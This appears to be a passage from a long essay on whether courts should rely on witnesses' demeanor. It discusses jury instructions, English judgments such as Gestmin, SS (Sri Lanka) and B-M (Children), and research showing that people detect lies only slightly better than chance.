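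A Georgia pattern instruction lets jurors find criminal intent from a defendant's "words, conduct, demeanor, motive, and other circumstances". Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr treat this as encouragement to look for intent in how the defendant appears at trial. The words around "demeanor" suggest that it may instead mean behavior at the time of the alleged crime, such as a witness might describe. The instruction is ambiguous, and a juror could easily apply it to the defendant's demeanor in court.

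The proposed rule would presume that a defendant's demeanor is not evidence and make the prosecution justify any exception. Jurors could still, for example, compare the defendant with a witness's description of the attacker or consider whether the defendant was strong enough to commit the crime. Courts would not hide defendants from view under the proposal, partly because being seen can protect their dignity.

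### Why experts rarely testify about credibility

A psychologist could explain the research to jurors to correct their mistaken beliefs, but courts generally exclude expert evidence on credibility because they regard assessing it as the jury's job. *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception* (Denault, 2020) quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's statement in *R. v. Béland* (1987) that credibility is "well within the experience of judges and juries". The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), repeating a phrase from 1891 about jurors' "natural intelligence and their practical knowledge of men and the ways of men".

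Both cases were about polygraph tests, and their reasoning is stronger against an expert who would tell the jury that a particular witness is lying than against one who would explain only that honest people often fidget. Judging by the Edinburgh recordings, many jurors do not seem to know this already from experience.

Judges may not know it either. In 2019 a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia gave little weight to a man's testimony partly because he was seen to "cough, fidget, scratch his neck and at times appear quite nervous". Denault also reports that some Quebec judges attended talks by promoters of synergology, a supposed method of decoding gestures that has no support in peer-reviewed research. This is another reason to be cautious about admitting experts, since some who offer to testify might be selling a similar method.

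### Whether better instructions would help

The simplest remedy, and the minimum that *Handle with care* recommends, is for judges to stop telling jurors to look at body language. The paper's experiment cannot show how much difference this would make, because every jury heard the same direction. But the judge mentioned only "body language" in general, and the jurors supplied the ideas about eyes and hands themselves. They would still have those ideas if the phrase were deleted, though without the judge's encouragement to use them.

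A warning might do more, but a brief one may not be enough. The judge in the films had told jurors to make allowances for nerves. A few jurors reminded the others of this or said that they too would be twitching in court, but other jurors still treated nerves as suspicious. Every jury heard the advice, so there is no comparison group to show whether it reduced the problem. Telling jurors outright to ignore demeanor could even make them pay more attention to it.

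*Handle with care* reviews three experiments on fuller guidance:

- Coyle and Thomson (2014) told mock jurors which factors really are associated with truthfulness. The jurors understood the subject better afterwards, but the experiment was far removed from a real trial.
- Ellison and Munro (2009) had a judge or an expert explain to mock jurors how differently people react to rape and to recalling it. These jurors referred less often to the complainant's emotional state, and when the subject came up they were more likely to offer explanations for her calm.
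- Nitschke and colleagues (2022) gave mock jurors a judge's instruction about how trauma affects testimony. The jurors then rated the complainant as less credible however much emotion she showed. The researchers suspected that the instruction had left jurors unsure how to judge her at all. They ran the experiment online with written materials.

The second experiment is the most encouraging, partly because its jurors deliberated together. It also suggests that a judge can deliver the information, so courts could use it without lifting their ban on experts. But it dealt with only one belief, that a genuine rape victim will be visibly upset, and the same approach might not work as well for gaze or fidgeting. These results also don't show that jurors became better at telling honest witnesses from liars. A juror who stops holding calmness against a witness still needs a good reason to believe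 or disbelieve her.

How and when judges give a warning probably matters too. Jurors are more likely to follow an instruction when the judge explains the reason for it. They also often settle on a version of events early and interpret later evidence to fit, so a warning at the start of the trial would have a better chance of working than one at the end. In England, the 2024 guide suggests that judges advise jurors at the start of the trial not to let their notes distract them from watching the witnesses.

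## The case against demeanor, and the middle view, in the English courts

English judges decide most civil and family cases without a jury, so they can change how they use demeanor without new jury instructions. Since the 1960s, some judges have argued that they should rely on it much less, at first because memory is unreliable and only later because of research on lying. Judges who hear family cases have resisted, because those cases often come down to one person's word against another's.

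### Judges who doubted themselves

*Onassis v Vergottis*, a 1968 House of Lords case, concerned what people had said in business conversations. Lord Pearce, dissenting, said that credibility is a wider matter than demeanor (quoted by Child Protection Resource, a family law website). He warned that as time passes "the memory becomes fainter and the imagination becomes more active", and that witnesses who are emotional, or sure that they are morally in the right, can unconsciously invent a legal right they never had. He therefore called documents from the time "always of the utmost importance" (quoted by the barristers' chambers Farrar's Building).

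In 1973 another judge, MacKenna, questioned whether he could tell from a witness's manner or tone of voice who was telling the truth. A hesitant witness might be choosing words carefully or stalling, and an emphatic one might be sincere or acting. MacKenna said he relied on such signs as little as he could.

Lord Bingham, then a trial judge, quoted MacKenna with approval in "The Judge as Juror" (1985), an essay that Leggatt has found cited in more than 50 judgments. Bingham added that cultural differences make demeanor hard to interpret. If a Japanese witness turned sullen and hostile when a lawyer accused him of forging a document, Bingham could not say whether that suggested he had forged it. He wrote that relying on demeanor usually means attaching importance to departures from a norm "when there is in truth no norm" (quoted by suesspiciousminds). He also listed five ways of assessing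 a witness's evidence, with demeanor last. The main one was to check the evidence against facts that both sides accept or that other evidence clearly proves.

In the same year Robert Goff, an appeal judge, set out a method for fraud cases in *Armagas v Mundogas*. He said he had found it essential to test witnesses against facts "proved independently of their testimony", particularly documents, and to pay close attention to their motives and to the overall probabilities. In 2017 another judge, Mostyn, said this was good advice in any kind of case.

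These judges had no research to support their view. Leggatt points out that Bingham and the lawyers he quoted relied on courtroom experience and intuition. The judges who trusted demeanor had relied on the same kind of experience, so neither side could settle the argument by appealing to it.

### Memory and manner

Two of Leggatt's judgments are easily confused because he urges judges in both to trust testimony less. *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a commercial case, is about memory. Leggatt wrote that people mistake vivid or confident memories for accurate ones, although they rewrite a memory each time they retrieve it and can even come to remember someone else's experiences as their own. A lawsuit makes this worse, because a lawyer who knows which issues will decide the case often drafts the witness's statement long after the events.

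Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial trial should place "little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses recall of conversations, and should work from documents and known or probable facts. He thought cross-examination was still useful for probing the documents and gauging a witness's "personality, motivations and working practices".

None of this tells a judge how to spot a liar. The witness Leggatt had in mind was honest and wrong.

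In *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), a man seeking asylum told a tribunal that he had been tortured. The tribunal judge disbelieved him, and took more than three months to issue the decision. His lawyer argued that by then the judge would have forgotten the impression the man's demeanor had made. Leggatt replied that this impression had little value. A believable demeanor could not have made up for the many inconsistencies and improbabilities in the man's account. Under *SS (Sri Lanka)*, a delay of that length is a reason for an appeal tribunal to examine the findings with particular care, but not in itself a reason to set them aside.

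Leggatt gave two reasons that Bingham had not. One was the psychological research, which he cited through a summary by Wellborn. The other was that a judge who gives real weight to an impression of a witness has at best no rational basis for doing so, and at worst is acting on prejudice, perhaps unknowingly. The man's lawyer had suggested that immigration judges become experts in reading people of different nationalities from seeing so many of them. Leggatt thought it would be hubristic for any judge to believe this. But he accepted that it was impossible, "and perhaps undesirable", to completely ignore the impression a witness makes.

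In November 2018 a family judge in Liverpool, Greensmith, followed these remarks when deciding whether a woman could testify out of her brother's sight. He noted that the Judicial College was already training judges in every jurisdiction to be "very circumspect" about demeanor.

Leggatt's 2022 lecture added the missing legal argument that courts are not bound by the old cases that assume demeanor is valuable. Courts follow precedent only on questions of law, and he treats the value of demeanor as a question of fact. He also noted that many judgments still contain a section recording the judge's impression of each witness, which would be pointless if judges thought those impressions deserved little weight.

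The lecture covers what should replace demeanor in much less detail. Leggatt had planned to describe how inconsistencies and cross-examination can expose lies, but ran out of time.

### Reading the file before judging the witness

The English judges' alternative to relying on demeanor is mostly to consider the evidence in a particular order. The judge starts with undisputed facts and contemporaneous documents, meaning records made at the time of the events, before the dispute arose. Each side's account has to fit these. Next the judge considers what each person had reason to do and how likely each account is in the ordinary course of events, which lawyers call inherent probability. The judge decides whom to believe only after these steps.

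*Dutta*, a 2020 High Court decision, shows why the order matters. At a cosmetic surgeon's disciplinary hearing, a former patient told the tribunal that the surgeon, Dr. Dutta, had pressed her into breast surgery about ten years earlier by offering a limited-time discount. Dutta denied it, and some of the clinic's records supported him. When his lawyer showed her the records, she said they were fakes, although the General Medical Council, which brought the charges, did not claim that anyone had tampered with them. The tribunal believed her.

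According to Farrar's Building, the judge, Warby, found three errors in this. The tribunal first asked whether it believed the patient, and only then turned to the records. It based its belief largely, if not entirely, on her demeanor. Having made up its mind, it then asked whether the records were enough to rule her story out. In effect, this required Dutta to prove his innocence, when the council should have had to prove its case.

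Warby did not need to find that the patient had lied, because honest people can construct false memories. When the records contradicted her, she explained them away. Warby set aside the tribunal's findings on the discount. Both lines of criticism apply to the case, because the patient's confident manner had made a doubtful memory look reliable.

### The hotel in Trowbridge

A fuller example comes from July 2026. Audrey and Edward Marshall wanted to retire from running a hotel in Trowbridge, in the west of England. A businessman who had planned to buy and develop it dropped out early in 2019, and they converted the site into houses themselves. Eamonn Wynne, whose company did much of the building work, later sued them. He said that by February 8, 2019 they had agreed orally to cover the building costs, pay him £1,500 a week and give him or his company a third of the profits. The Marshalls denied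 it. Judge Paul Matthews found for them, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Falk (2026) gave the reasons in *E J W Builders Limited & Anor v Audrey Marshall & Ors*, and Warby, by then an appeal judge, agreed.

Two of the judge's findings went unchallenged on appeal. On June 17, 2019, the parties had entered into a standard building contract for £825,000 that made no mention of a salary or a share of profits. And Wynne did not properly meet the Marshalls until March 2019, the month after the supposed agreement.

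Wynne had documents of his own. On February 8 he had sent a finance broker a WhatsApp message describing his involvement as "the build cost plus a share in the profits". In June a secretary acting for him emailed solicitors to ask for a contract splitting the profits three ways. A profit forecast from January 2020 had a line for a "Partners Split". The most awkward document for the Marshalls was a February 2020 email from their own solicitor, which referred to a "profit share agreement" with a third going to Wynne's company.

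The weight of each document depends on who wrote it and what it can prove. Most of these came from Wynne's side, so they showed what he thought he would get. An email from his solicitor contained notes of a meeting in August 2019 at which Mrs. Marshall suggested a personal gift to him, which is different from owing him a share. The Marshalls' solicitor wrote when Wynne was proposing to put up his own property as security for more funding, a plan that soon fell through. The June emails gave a third each to the Marshalls, Mrs. Marshall's son and Wynne, but Wynne said in court that the couple were to keep two thirds.

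Motive and probability also favored the Marshalls. They needed the profits for their retirement, yet by Wynne's account they had promised him a third, even though he would bear none of the losses. Wynne argued that £825,000 covered only his building costs, so he must have expected to profit some other way. But a surveyor had recently costed the work at about £826,000, and such estimates normally include the builder's profit. Wynne had also insisted on a written building contract, and Falk asked why he had not insisted on putting the profit share in writing too if the parties had already agreed to it.

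Matthews still had to decide whom to believe. Wynne remembered events poorly and kept changing his answers, so Matthews would not rely on him without independent support. But he did not find Wynne dishonest. He concluded that Wynne had persuaded himself first that the Marshalls were willing to share profits, and later that they had agreed to.

In his judgment, Matthews discussed the witnesses before the documents, the reverse of the order Warby had recommended in *Dutta*. But someone who never saw Wynne testify can follow his reasons in Warby's order and reach the same result.

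On appeal, Wynne's barrister argued that contemporaneous documents should have primacy. Falk did not accept this. She wrote that documents often deserve a lot of weight and may be critical in deciding whether a witness is lying, but that they are "only part of an overall picture" that includes the testimony, people's motives and the inherent probabilities. Her reasoning limits the role of documents but does little to restore that of demeanor. Goff's formula had included motive and probability since 1985, and in this case they helped the side with the weaker documents.

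### When there is little on paper

The main defense of demeanor in the English courts comes from a case about abuse inside a family. Such abuse usually doesn't leave a trail of emails, as dealings between a builder and his clients do.

A family court judge had found that a man sexually abused two of his partner's daughters over several years, and that the mother knew and took part in some of it. One daughter, called B in the judgment, testified over four days. The judge described her evidence as "powerful and compelling, delivered calmly and quietly". The couple appealed, quoting Pearce, *Gestmin* and *SS (Sri Lanka)* to argue that the judge had relied too much on B's demeanor.

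Jackson (2021), in *B-M (Children)*, rejected the argument. He reasoned that remarks about recollections of business conversations, or about a late tribunal decision, do not simply transfer to a family case. The Court of Appeal had already said in *Kogan v Martin* (2019) that *Gestmin* does not lay down a general rule. Jackson agreed that judges should not normally decide credibility solely on how a witness gives evidence. But he wrote that where documents are unlikely to supply the facts, a judge can properly take into account the impression the witness made, while allowing for the pressure of testifying.

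Jackson had two further reasons. Family courts have to predict what people will do as well as decide what happened, and demeanor may help to show "what sort of a person the witness truly is". And when children give evidence, judges are expected to consider how they give it, because experience of listening to children makes a judge sensitive to signs that an allegation is sound or unsound. He hoped that judges in ordinary family cases would give "short shrift" to lawyers who dwelt on the contrary quotations.

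The trial judge in that case had substantial evidence besides demeanor. Both girls had kept to their accounts over time and under long cross-examination, the man had been living in or visiting the home when they said the abuse happened, and B's account was full of specific detail. The mother did not challenge 12 of the 19 findings. The couple would probably have lost even if the court had only read a transcript.

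Taken as a general rule, though, Jackson's position has a gap, because a lack of documents does not make a witness's manner more informative. It leaves less evidence to outweigh that manner, so a weak signal can decide the case. Jackson cites no research for the idea that experience teaches judges to recognize sound allegations, and family judges, like other judges, rarely find out when they were wrong. His point about prediction is better, since a family court does need to know what a parent is like. But a few days in a witness box are an odd sample of how someone behaves at home, and Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr object when jurors read character from appearance in the same way.

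Jackson and Leggatt agree on more than their language suggests. Both think that a judge shouldn't decide a case on demeanor alone, but can't ignore it completely either. They disagree about whether a convincing manner can make up for flaws in a witness's story. Leggatt said in *SS (Sri Lanka)* that it could not. Jackson quoted with approval an earlier appeal judge, Munby, who said that a witness alleging abuse may grossly exaggerate and even lie, but can still leave the judge convinced of the essentials, "perhaps because of the way in which she gives her evidence".

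Munby was right that one lie does not make a whole account false. English judges routinely remind themselves, as Child Protection Resource explains, that people lie out of shame, panic or misplaced loyalty as well as guilt. That is a good reason not to reject the rest of a witness's story, but the judge still needs a reason to believe it, and on Leggatt's view that reason has to be something other than the witness's manner.

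Family judges often try to use demeanor subject to a warning. Under one such direction, reproduced in vLex's *A Father v A Mother*, the judge may take demeanor into account but should remember that on emotive subjects a truthful witness may stumble and a liar may seem composed. A judge who takes this warning seriously can infer very little from either stumbling or composure.

### Two fathers

Leggatt used two judgments from July 2022 to illustrate how far judges differ. In each, a family court heard testimony from a baby's father and had to decide how the baby was injured. One possibility was that the father had done it deliberately.

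In *A Local Authority v BB*, the judge directed herself, citing Bingham and *SS (Sri Lanka)*, that it is unsafe to infer honesty from demeanor. The case concerned a baby with several fractures from the first weeks of life and a very rare inherited genetic variant. According to 1GC's *A Local Authority v BB & Ors [2022] EWFC 105*, an account by a barristers' chambers, the court found the fractures genuinely unexplained, and the local authority did not prove that anyone had inflicted them.

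Five days later, in *A Local Authority v AA*, another judge gave substantial weight to a father's demeanor. His nine-month-old daughter had bleeding around the brain and in the eyes. He said she had fallen off a bed, and the local authority said he had shaken her. The judge found him "honest" and "wholly believable". She concluded that he probably had not shaken the baby, according to CaseMine's summary of the decision, *A Local Authority v AA & Anor*.

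Both fathers were cleared, so we can't tell from these two cases whether using demeanor changed a result or which approach was more accurate. *AA* is more revealing because the medical experts generally thought shaking more likely. The judge had other reasons to disagree with them. There were no bruises or broken bones, the family had no history of violence or drug abuse, and some research suggested that a short fall could occasionally cause such injuries. But the father's believability must also have carried some weight against the medical opinion.

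CaseMine reports that the judge also relied on the father's distress when he called an ambulance, which she thought inconsistent with deliberate deception. But a father who had just shaken his baby in a moment of anger might sound equally distressed. The judge could have reached the same result with less risk by saying that the injuries had more than one plausible cause and that the local authority had not met its burden of proof.

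### Who keeps the records

Documents can mislead a court as badly as witnesses can, and a method that starts with documents gives a dishonest party a good reason to forge them. In *COPA v Wright*, the 2024 case about whether Craig Wright had invented Bitcoin, the other side alleged that he had forged documents. 3willows' *Evidence* reproduces the passage in which the judge quoted Goff and *Gestmin*, then added that a court must first be satisfied that supposedly contemporaneous documents are reliable.

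A genuine document can also record only one side's view, as Wynne's WhatsApp message did. Courts have to ask who wrote the document, what that person knew, and whether the other side saw it and objected. Falk said it would obviously be wrong to ignore whatever a party wrote in its own favor.

Even that may not be enough if one party can't read. In *Singh v Bains*, Miles (2026) describes two men who ran drinks and retail businesses together. Sukhwinder Singh said that Makhan Singh Bains had orally agreed to give him half the shares in a company. Bains, who was illiterate and spoke very little English, said he had agreed only to share the profits. Much of the paperwork supported Singh's account. A filing at the official companies register listed the two men as joint holders of the company's only share, and their accountant had written to the Home Office that Singh was a shareholder.

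The trial judge found that the accountant had probably made the filings on Singh's instructions, without Bains's involvement. The accountant had also signed three witness statements with very different accounts. A judge who simply preferred documents to testimony might have taken half of Bains's company from him based on records that Bains could not read.

Singh lost mainly because his story kept changing. He gave different dates for the agreement, and he first called another company his own but later said the partners had owned it jointly. A transcript would show these contradictions. On appeal, Miles thought the trial judge should not have taken the witnesses one by one, because that can lead a judge to assess each person's credibility in isolation. He recommended going through the events in order and testing each piece of evidence against the others. But the men had done business informally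 and left few records of what they intended, so the judge had been entitled to concentrate on their testimony.

Miles also relied on the trial judge's advantage in "hearing and observing" the witnesses, and said that transcripts were no substitute. In July 2026 another appeal judge, Popplewell, put the same advantage first among four reasons for deferring to trial judges. Leggatt had said in 2018 that courts generally no longer justified deference in that way, but some evidently still do.

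The method is also less useful when records have disappeared. In *South Tees Development Corporation v PD Teesport* (2024), witnesses were trying to remember how people had used rights of way in the 1970s and 1980s, and the surviving documents were incomplete. The judge, Rajah, said that where documents add little, a court should look for other "secure footholds" in the evidence, if there are any. This is closer to Goff's original proposal, which was to look for facts that did not depend on the witness's word. Documents were only the most convenient source of them. A building contract can provide such facts, and so can proof of who was living in a house.

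Sometimes a judge has nothing except demeanor to help choose between two accounts. A judge who will not use it may then have to say that neither account is more likely and decide the case on the burden of proof, so that whoever brought it loses. English law allows this only as a last resort, when the evidence supports no reasonable finding either way. In a child protection case it could mean sending a child back to an abuser, which helps to explain why family judges want to keep every source of information they can. But if demeanor is almost no help in detecting lies, using it would not make those decisions safer and would only hide from the judge and the family how uncertain the decisions were.

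## How often people can tell a lie from the truth

English family judges keep using demeanor partly because in some cases they have little other evidence. How much this helps them depends on how often people can tell whether a speaker is lying by watching and listening.

The standard estimate comes from Bond and DePaulo's analysis of 206 reports from 1941 to 2005. Across 292 groups of observers who sorted statements into truths and lies, average accuracy was 53.98%. Observers correctly identified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies, which means they believed slightly more than half of the lies.

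Averages for single groups ranged from 31% to 73%, but half of them fell between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven exceeded 60%. The extreme results came from studies with few judgments. The study with the most judgments, 10,304, found an accuracy of 54.30%. After allowing for chance differences in which observers took part, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of 4.52 percentage points, so most experimental set-ups would have a true average between about 49% and 58%. Publication bias does not seem to explain the overall average, because the 73 unpublished reports found almost the same accuracy as the published ones.

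The 54% reflects words as well as demeanor, since most observers could both hear and see the sender. With only silent video, observers were right about 50.5% of the time. In 21 comparisons, observers who had already seen the sender averaged 55.91%, against 52.26% for those who had not. A judge who listens to a witness for two days also has this advantage, which averaged less than four percentage points.

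Experiments since 2005 have mostly given similar results:

- Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, reused an experiment in which 50 people answered eight questions each, some truthfully and some not, and judged one another's answers. The 19,348 usable judgments were 55% correct.
- In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California, San Diego, recorded 200 videos about news events, half of them false. The researchers paid observers for correct answers, and the observers still did little better than chance.
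- *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* reports 394 decisions, of which 52.3% were correct. Autistic observers believed 74% of the lies and the others believed 56%.
- In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 217 Arabic speakers each judged one interview. They were right about 79% of the truth-tellers and 47% of the liars.

The last of these works out at 63% accuracy overall, well above the usual figure, but some of the observers had been told which cues to use. The whole gain came from recognizing truth-tellers more often, and they missed lies as often as other observers did. In October 2026, Loconte, Festor and colleagues still described people, including professionals, as often no better than chance in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, a review of software that looks for lies in text.

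### The same ability on two scales

Bond and DePaulo describe people's ability to tell lies from truths in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. In one passage, they say people do slightly better than they would by flipping a coin, based on percentages and a statistic called d′, which averaged 0.24. In another, they call the ability "nontrivial" and larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study, based on a different statistic called d, which was about 0.40.

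Observers believed 61.34% of the truths and 52.45% of the lies, a difference of about 9 points. The effect size d is this difference divided by the standard deviation among observers, which measures how much their scores vary. A 9-point difference and a d of 0.40 imply a standard deviation of roughly 22 points.

The other statistic, d′, measures the gap relative to how much statements vary in apparent honesty. Suppose an observer answers "truth" whenever a statement seems honest enough, and apparent honesty follows one bell curve for truths and another for lies. Then d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. On a standard bell curve, 61.34% corresponds to a position of 0.29 and 52.45% to 0.06, so the distance is 0.23. (Bond and DePaulo's 0.24 averages separate calculations for each group.) Two curves that close together overlap by about 90%, so even an observer who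 favored neither answer could get only about 55% right.

The statistic d mainly shows how consistently observers beat chance, while d′ shows how different lies seem from truths. A court judging one witness needs d′. Having observers judge more statements can also raise d without making them more skilled, because their accuracy percentages then vary less. In the experiment that Levine, Daiku and Masip reused, each observer judged nearly 400 answers, and the observers' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 3 points. Beating chance by 5 points therefore gave a d of about 1.7, which sounds very large even though the observers were wrong 45% of the time.

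Levine, Daiku and Masip rightly call it factually incorrect to round 54% down to chance. Hundreds of experiments have found a real advantage, but it is too small to be much use in a single case. Even Bond and DePaulo, who defend describing the advantage as larger, conclude that many lies are undetectable for people who must judge on the spot without special aids.

### What a verdict of "lie" is worth

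Suppose 100 witnesses testify and 10 of them lie. An observer with the average accuracy rates from the experiments will correctly identify about 5 of the liars, but will also judge about 35 of the 90 honest witnesses to be lying. About 12% of the observer's 40 judgments that a witness is lying will therefore be correct.

An observer's verdict only slightly changes the chance that a witness is lying. If that chance was 10% beforehand, a verdict of "lie" raises it to 12%, and a verdict of "truth" lowers it to just under 9%.

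Observers say "lie" about 47.55% of the time when a statement is a lie and 38.66% of the time when it is true. The ratio of these figures is 1.23, so a judgment of "lie" multiplies the odds that the statement is a lie by 1.23, whatever the starting odds. If the odds that a witness is lying start at 1 to 9, they rise to 1.23 to 9. The evidence would have to multiply the starting odds by nine to make it as likely as not that the witness was lying.

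| Chance of lying before | After a verdict of "lie" | After a verdict of "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 9% |
| 30% | 35% | 27% |
| 50% | 55% | 46% |
| 80% | 83% | 77% |

The row for 50% is close to what Bond and DePaulo found directly. In experiments with equal numbers of truths and lies, 55.84% of the "lie" verdicts were correct.

Demeanor is weak evidence, but a judge can fairly weigh it with everything else, since courts often hear evidence that only slightly changes the odds. In a civil case, where the judge decides what is more likely than not, the impression that a witness is lying should change the judge's conclusion only if the rest of the evidence already puts the chance of lying at about 45% or more. If the chance is lower, a judge who lets the impression decide the case has given it too much weight.

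In experiments, observers were no better at telling lies from truths when they used a rating scale than when they answered yes or no. The average d was 0.34 for rating scales and 0.41 for yes-or-no answers. A yes-or-no verdict could hide the difference between a faint suspicion and a strong one, and judges might be able to rely on the strong ones. Rating scales should have picked this up, since an observer can rate one sender as slightly doubtful and another as plainly dishonest.

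The table also assumes that observers judge witnesses in court as they judge speakers in the laboratory. A more suspicious juror would judge more liars and more honest witnesses to be lying, which would change the multiplier somewhat. It would still be small for anyone whose impressions of lies and truths overlap by 90%.

### Why people lean toward belief

On average, the observers called about 57% of statements true, although usually only half were. Some groups were much more suspicious than others, but a group's share of "truth" answers had practically no relation to its accuracy. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths.

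The same seems to hold for individuals. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes large replication studies in which people who generally trust others believed more statements but judged them no more or less accurately.

One explanation is truth-default theory, the work of the communication researcher Timothy Levine. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, argues that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious, and that this presumption is useful because most of what people tell each other is honest. He calls the resulting pattern, higher accuracy on truths than on lies, the veracity effect. Because of it, an average over truths and lies can mislead, since it describes neither. (He attributes the small edge over chance to a few people who are very bad liars.)

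Levine and Hee Sun Park turned this into a formula for predicting accuracy in any setting. Overall accuracy equals the accuracy on truths times the share of statements that are true, plus the accuracy on lies times the share that are lies. For the 100 witnesses above, this gives 60%, but someone who believed all of them would be right 90% of the time.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), an article in *Communication Research*, uses truth-default theory to reanalyze the data from Bond and DePaulo's review. It focuses on truth bias, the tendency to believe what people say, and on the effects of using equal numbers of truths and lies, as nearly every experiment does. In such an experiment, truth bias gains about as many correct answers as it loses, so it barely changes overall accuracy. In court, it could raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many of the witnesses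 were lying.

The psychologist Street disagrees that people believe others by default. His account, the Adaptive Lie Detector, holds that observers learn very little from behavior, so they make an informed guess from whatever else they know about the situation. If most people they meet are honest, "truth" is a good guess. Levine's theory implies that a juror will tend to believe a witness until something triggers suspicion, whereas Street's implies that a juror who knows the witness stands to gain a large sum may lean toward disbelief from the start.

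People's tendency to believe or disbelieve a speaker comes from what they expect of speakers in general. It does not help them tell which of two witnesses is lying, and that is usually what a court must decide.

### Professionals

The most natural objection is that the observers were mostly college students. Judges and police officers question people for a living, so one might expect them to be better at detecting lies.

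Bond and DePaulo analyzed results for 2,842 observers whose work supposedly gave them practice at detecting lies, including judges, detectives, customs officials, psychiatrists and auditors. These professionals were right 54.51% of the time, and other observers 53.31%. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for features of the experiments, such as whether observers could hear the person they were judging. The adjusted figures were 53.81% for professionals and 53.29% for the others. The fairest test is to show both groups the same statements. In 19 studies that did this, the professionals did very slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

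Another review from 2006, by Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer, had nearly the same results, with accuracy of 55.5% for professionals and 54.2% for students. Levine, Daiku and Masip write that Aamodt and Custer also found accuracy was unrelated to age, education, cognitive ability, experience or personality traits such as extroversion.

*Who Can Catch a Liar?* (1991), by Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan, reports a test of 509 people, including judges, police officers, psychiatrists, students and several kinds of federal agent. Everyone watched a film of ten people who were either lying or telling the truth about their feelings. Only the Secret Service agents did better than chance, judging about 64% correctly.

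This is weak evidence about both judges and the Secret Service. In a 2008 review that Levine, Daiku and Masip cite, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the standard deviation among senders is about seven times that among observers. A film with ten senders may happen to include several who are unusually easy or hard to read, so its result might not hold with a different film. A good test of judges would use many more senders and have them talk about events, as witnesses do.

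Evidence on judges is missing, but the traditional view that they can detect lies from demeanor would hold only if they were much better at it than detectives and customs officers. That would be surprising, because judges get no more feedback on their mistakes.

### Are a few people gifted?

Even with an average of 54%, a few people could be excellent at detecting lies while most are guessing. In 2004 O'Sullivan and Ekman reported testing more than 12,000 people and finding 29 "wizards", who scored very highly on a first test and did well on others.

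When thousands of people are tested, some will score high by luck. If 12,000 people took a ten-item test and all guessed, about 130 would get at least nine answers right. A second test would eliminate most of them, but some would be lucky twice. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal argued in 2007 that chance could explain the results O'Sullivan and Ekman had attributed to exceptional skill, though they allowed that such "wizards" might exist. O'Sullivan replied that they had misrepresented how she and Ekman chose their experts.

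Bond and DePaulo's 2008 review tested whether observers' scores vary more than they would by chance. A person with a true accuracy of 54% who judges 16 statements, the typical number, will often score 12 points too high or too low. Among dozens of such people, the best and worst scores will be far apart even if everyone is equally able. Across the studies, the gap between the best and worst observers averaged 44.38 percentage points, compared with the 44.18 expected from chance alone.

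The review found that people differed mainly in how readily they believed others, and very little in how well they detected lies. If many experiments had included even one person who could reliably spot lies, the top scores should have been higher than luck could explain, and they weren't. The review does not rule out a few gifted people in the population, since most experiments would not have tested one.

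Longer tests reduce the effect of luck on scores. Levine, Daiku and Masip analyzed data from 50 observers who each made nearly 400 judgments. If the observers had all been equally able, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The actual figure was 3, which shows how similar ordinary observers are in ability. The experiment is poorly suited to finding a one-in-a-thousand talent, because it tested so few people and used only short answers about things such as holidays and classes.

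A simple way to test someone who claims to be unusually good at detecting lies would be to have them judge 100 new statements from many different senders. An ordinary observer would almost never get 80 right, so one score of 80 would be impressive and a second would be convincing. Bond and DePaulo note that researchers occasionally report accuracy of about 70%, but on tests with few statements or for only some of the observers. They think random variation is the most plausible reason.

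Even if a few people are exceptionally good at detecting lies, courts don't test for this ability when choosing judges or jurors. A litigant would have no way to know whether the judge was one of those few or one of the many who wrongly believe they are.

### Investigators who see more lies

Experience seems to change people's answers without making those answers more accurate. In *"He's Guilty!"* (2002), Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin found that experienced and trained investigators were no better than other people at telling who was lying, but were more likely to judge a speaker deceptive, a tendency they called investigator bias.

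Bond and DePaulo found a milder version among professionals in general, who called 52% of statements true where other observers called 56% true. When both groups judged the same statements, the difference shrank to less than two points and could have been due to chance. Bond and DePaulo suggest that professionals might be warier partly because they were judging members of other groups, whereas students in the typical experiment judge other students, often from the same university. People may be reluctant to think that someone like themselves is lying. A judge, too, may have little in common with a witness.

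An observer who becomes more suspicious, but no better at telling lies from truths, catches more liars and also accuses more honest people. An investigator with the average observer's ability (a d′ of 0.24) might be suspicious enough to flag 65% of liars. Among the same 100 witnesses, 10 of them lying, this investigator would catch six or seven liars, compared with about five for the average observer, but would also accuse about 50 of the 90 honest witnesses, up from 35. That is roughly nine more false accusations for each additional liar caught, and the investigator's "lie" verdicts would be right slightly less often than the average observer's.

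An investigator's suspicion can be reasonable. If most interviewed suspects lie, expecting lies will produce more correct answers than expecting honesty, just as truth bias does in ordinary life. The investigator goes wrong by mistaking this expectation for something seen in the suspect's face. An investigator who later testifies that the suspect looked evasive may be reporting little more than a belief about suspects in general, and would have thought honest suspects looked evasive too.

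## Gaze, fidgeting and nerves: what people look for and what liars do

Observers may do little better than chance because they watch for the wrong signs, in which case training could teach them the right ones. Or lying may hardly show in behavior, which would leave little to teach. The first explanation is tempting because people all over the world say they look for signs that are nearly useless.

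### What people say they look for

Most people expect liars to be visibly nervous. In *A World of Lies* (2006), Charles Bond and the Global Deception Research Team published two surveys covering 75 countries in total. Asked how they could tell that someone was lying, almost two thirds of respondents mentioned averted gaze. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, report that the most common belief about lying in 51 of 58 countries was that it is linked to gaze. In other surveys, people say that liars fidget, shift in their seats, stumble over their words and speak in a higher voice.

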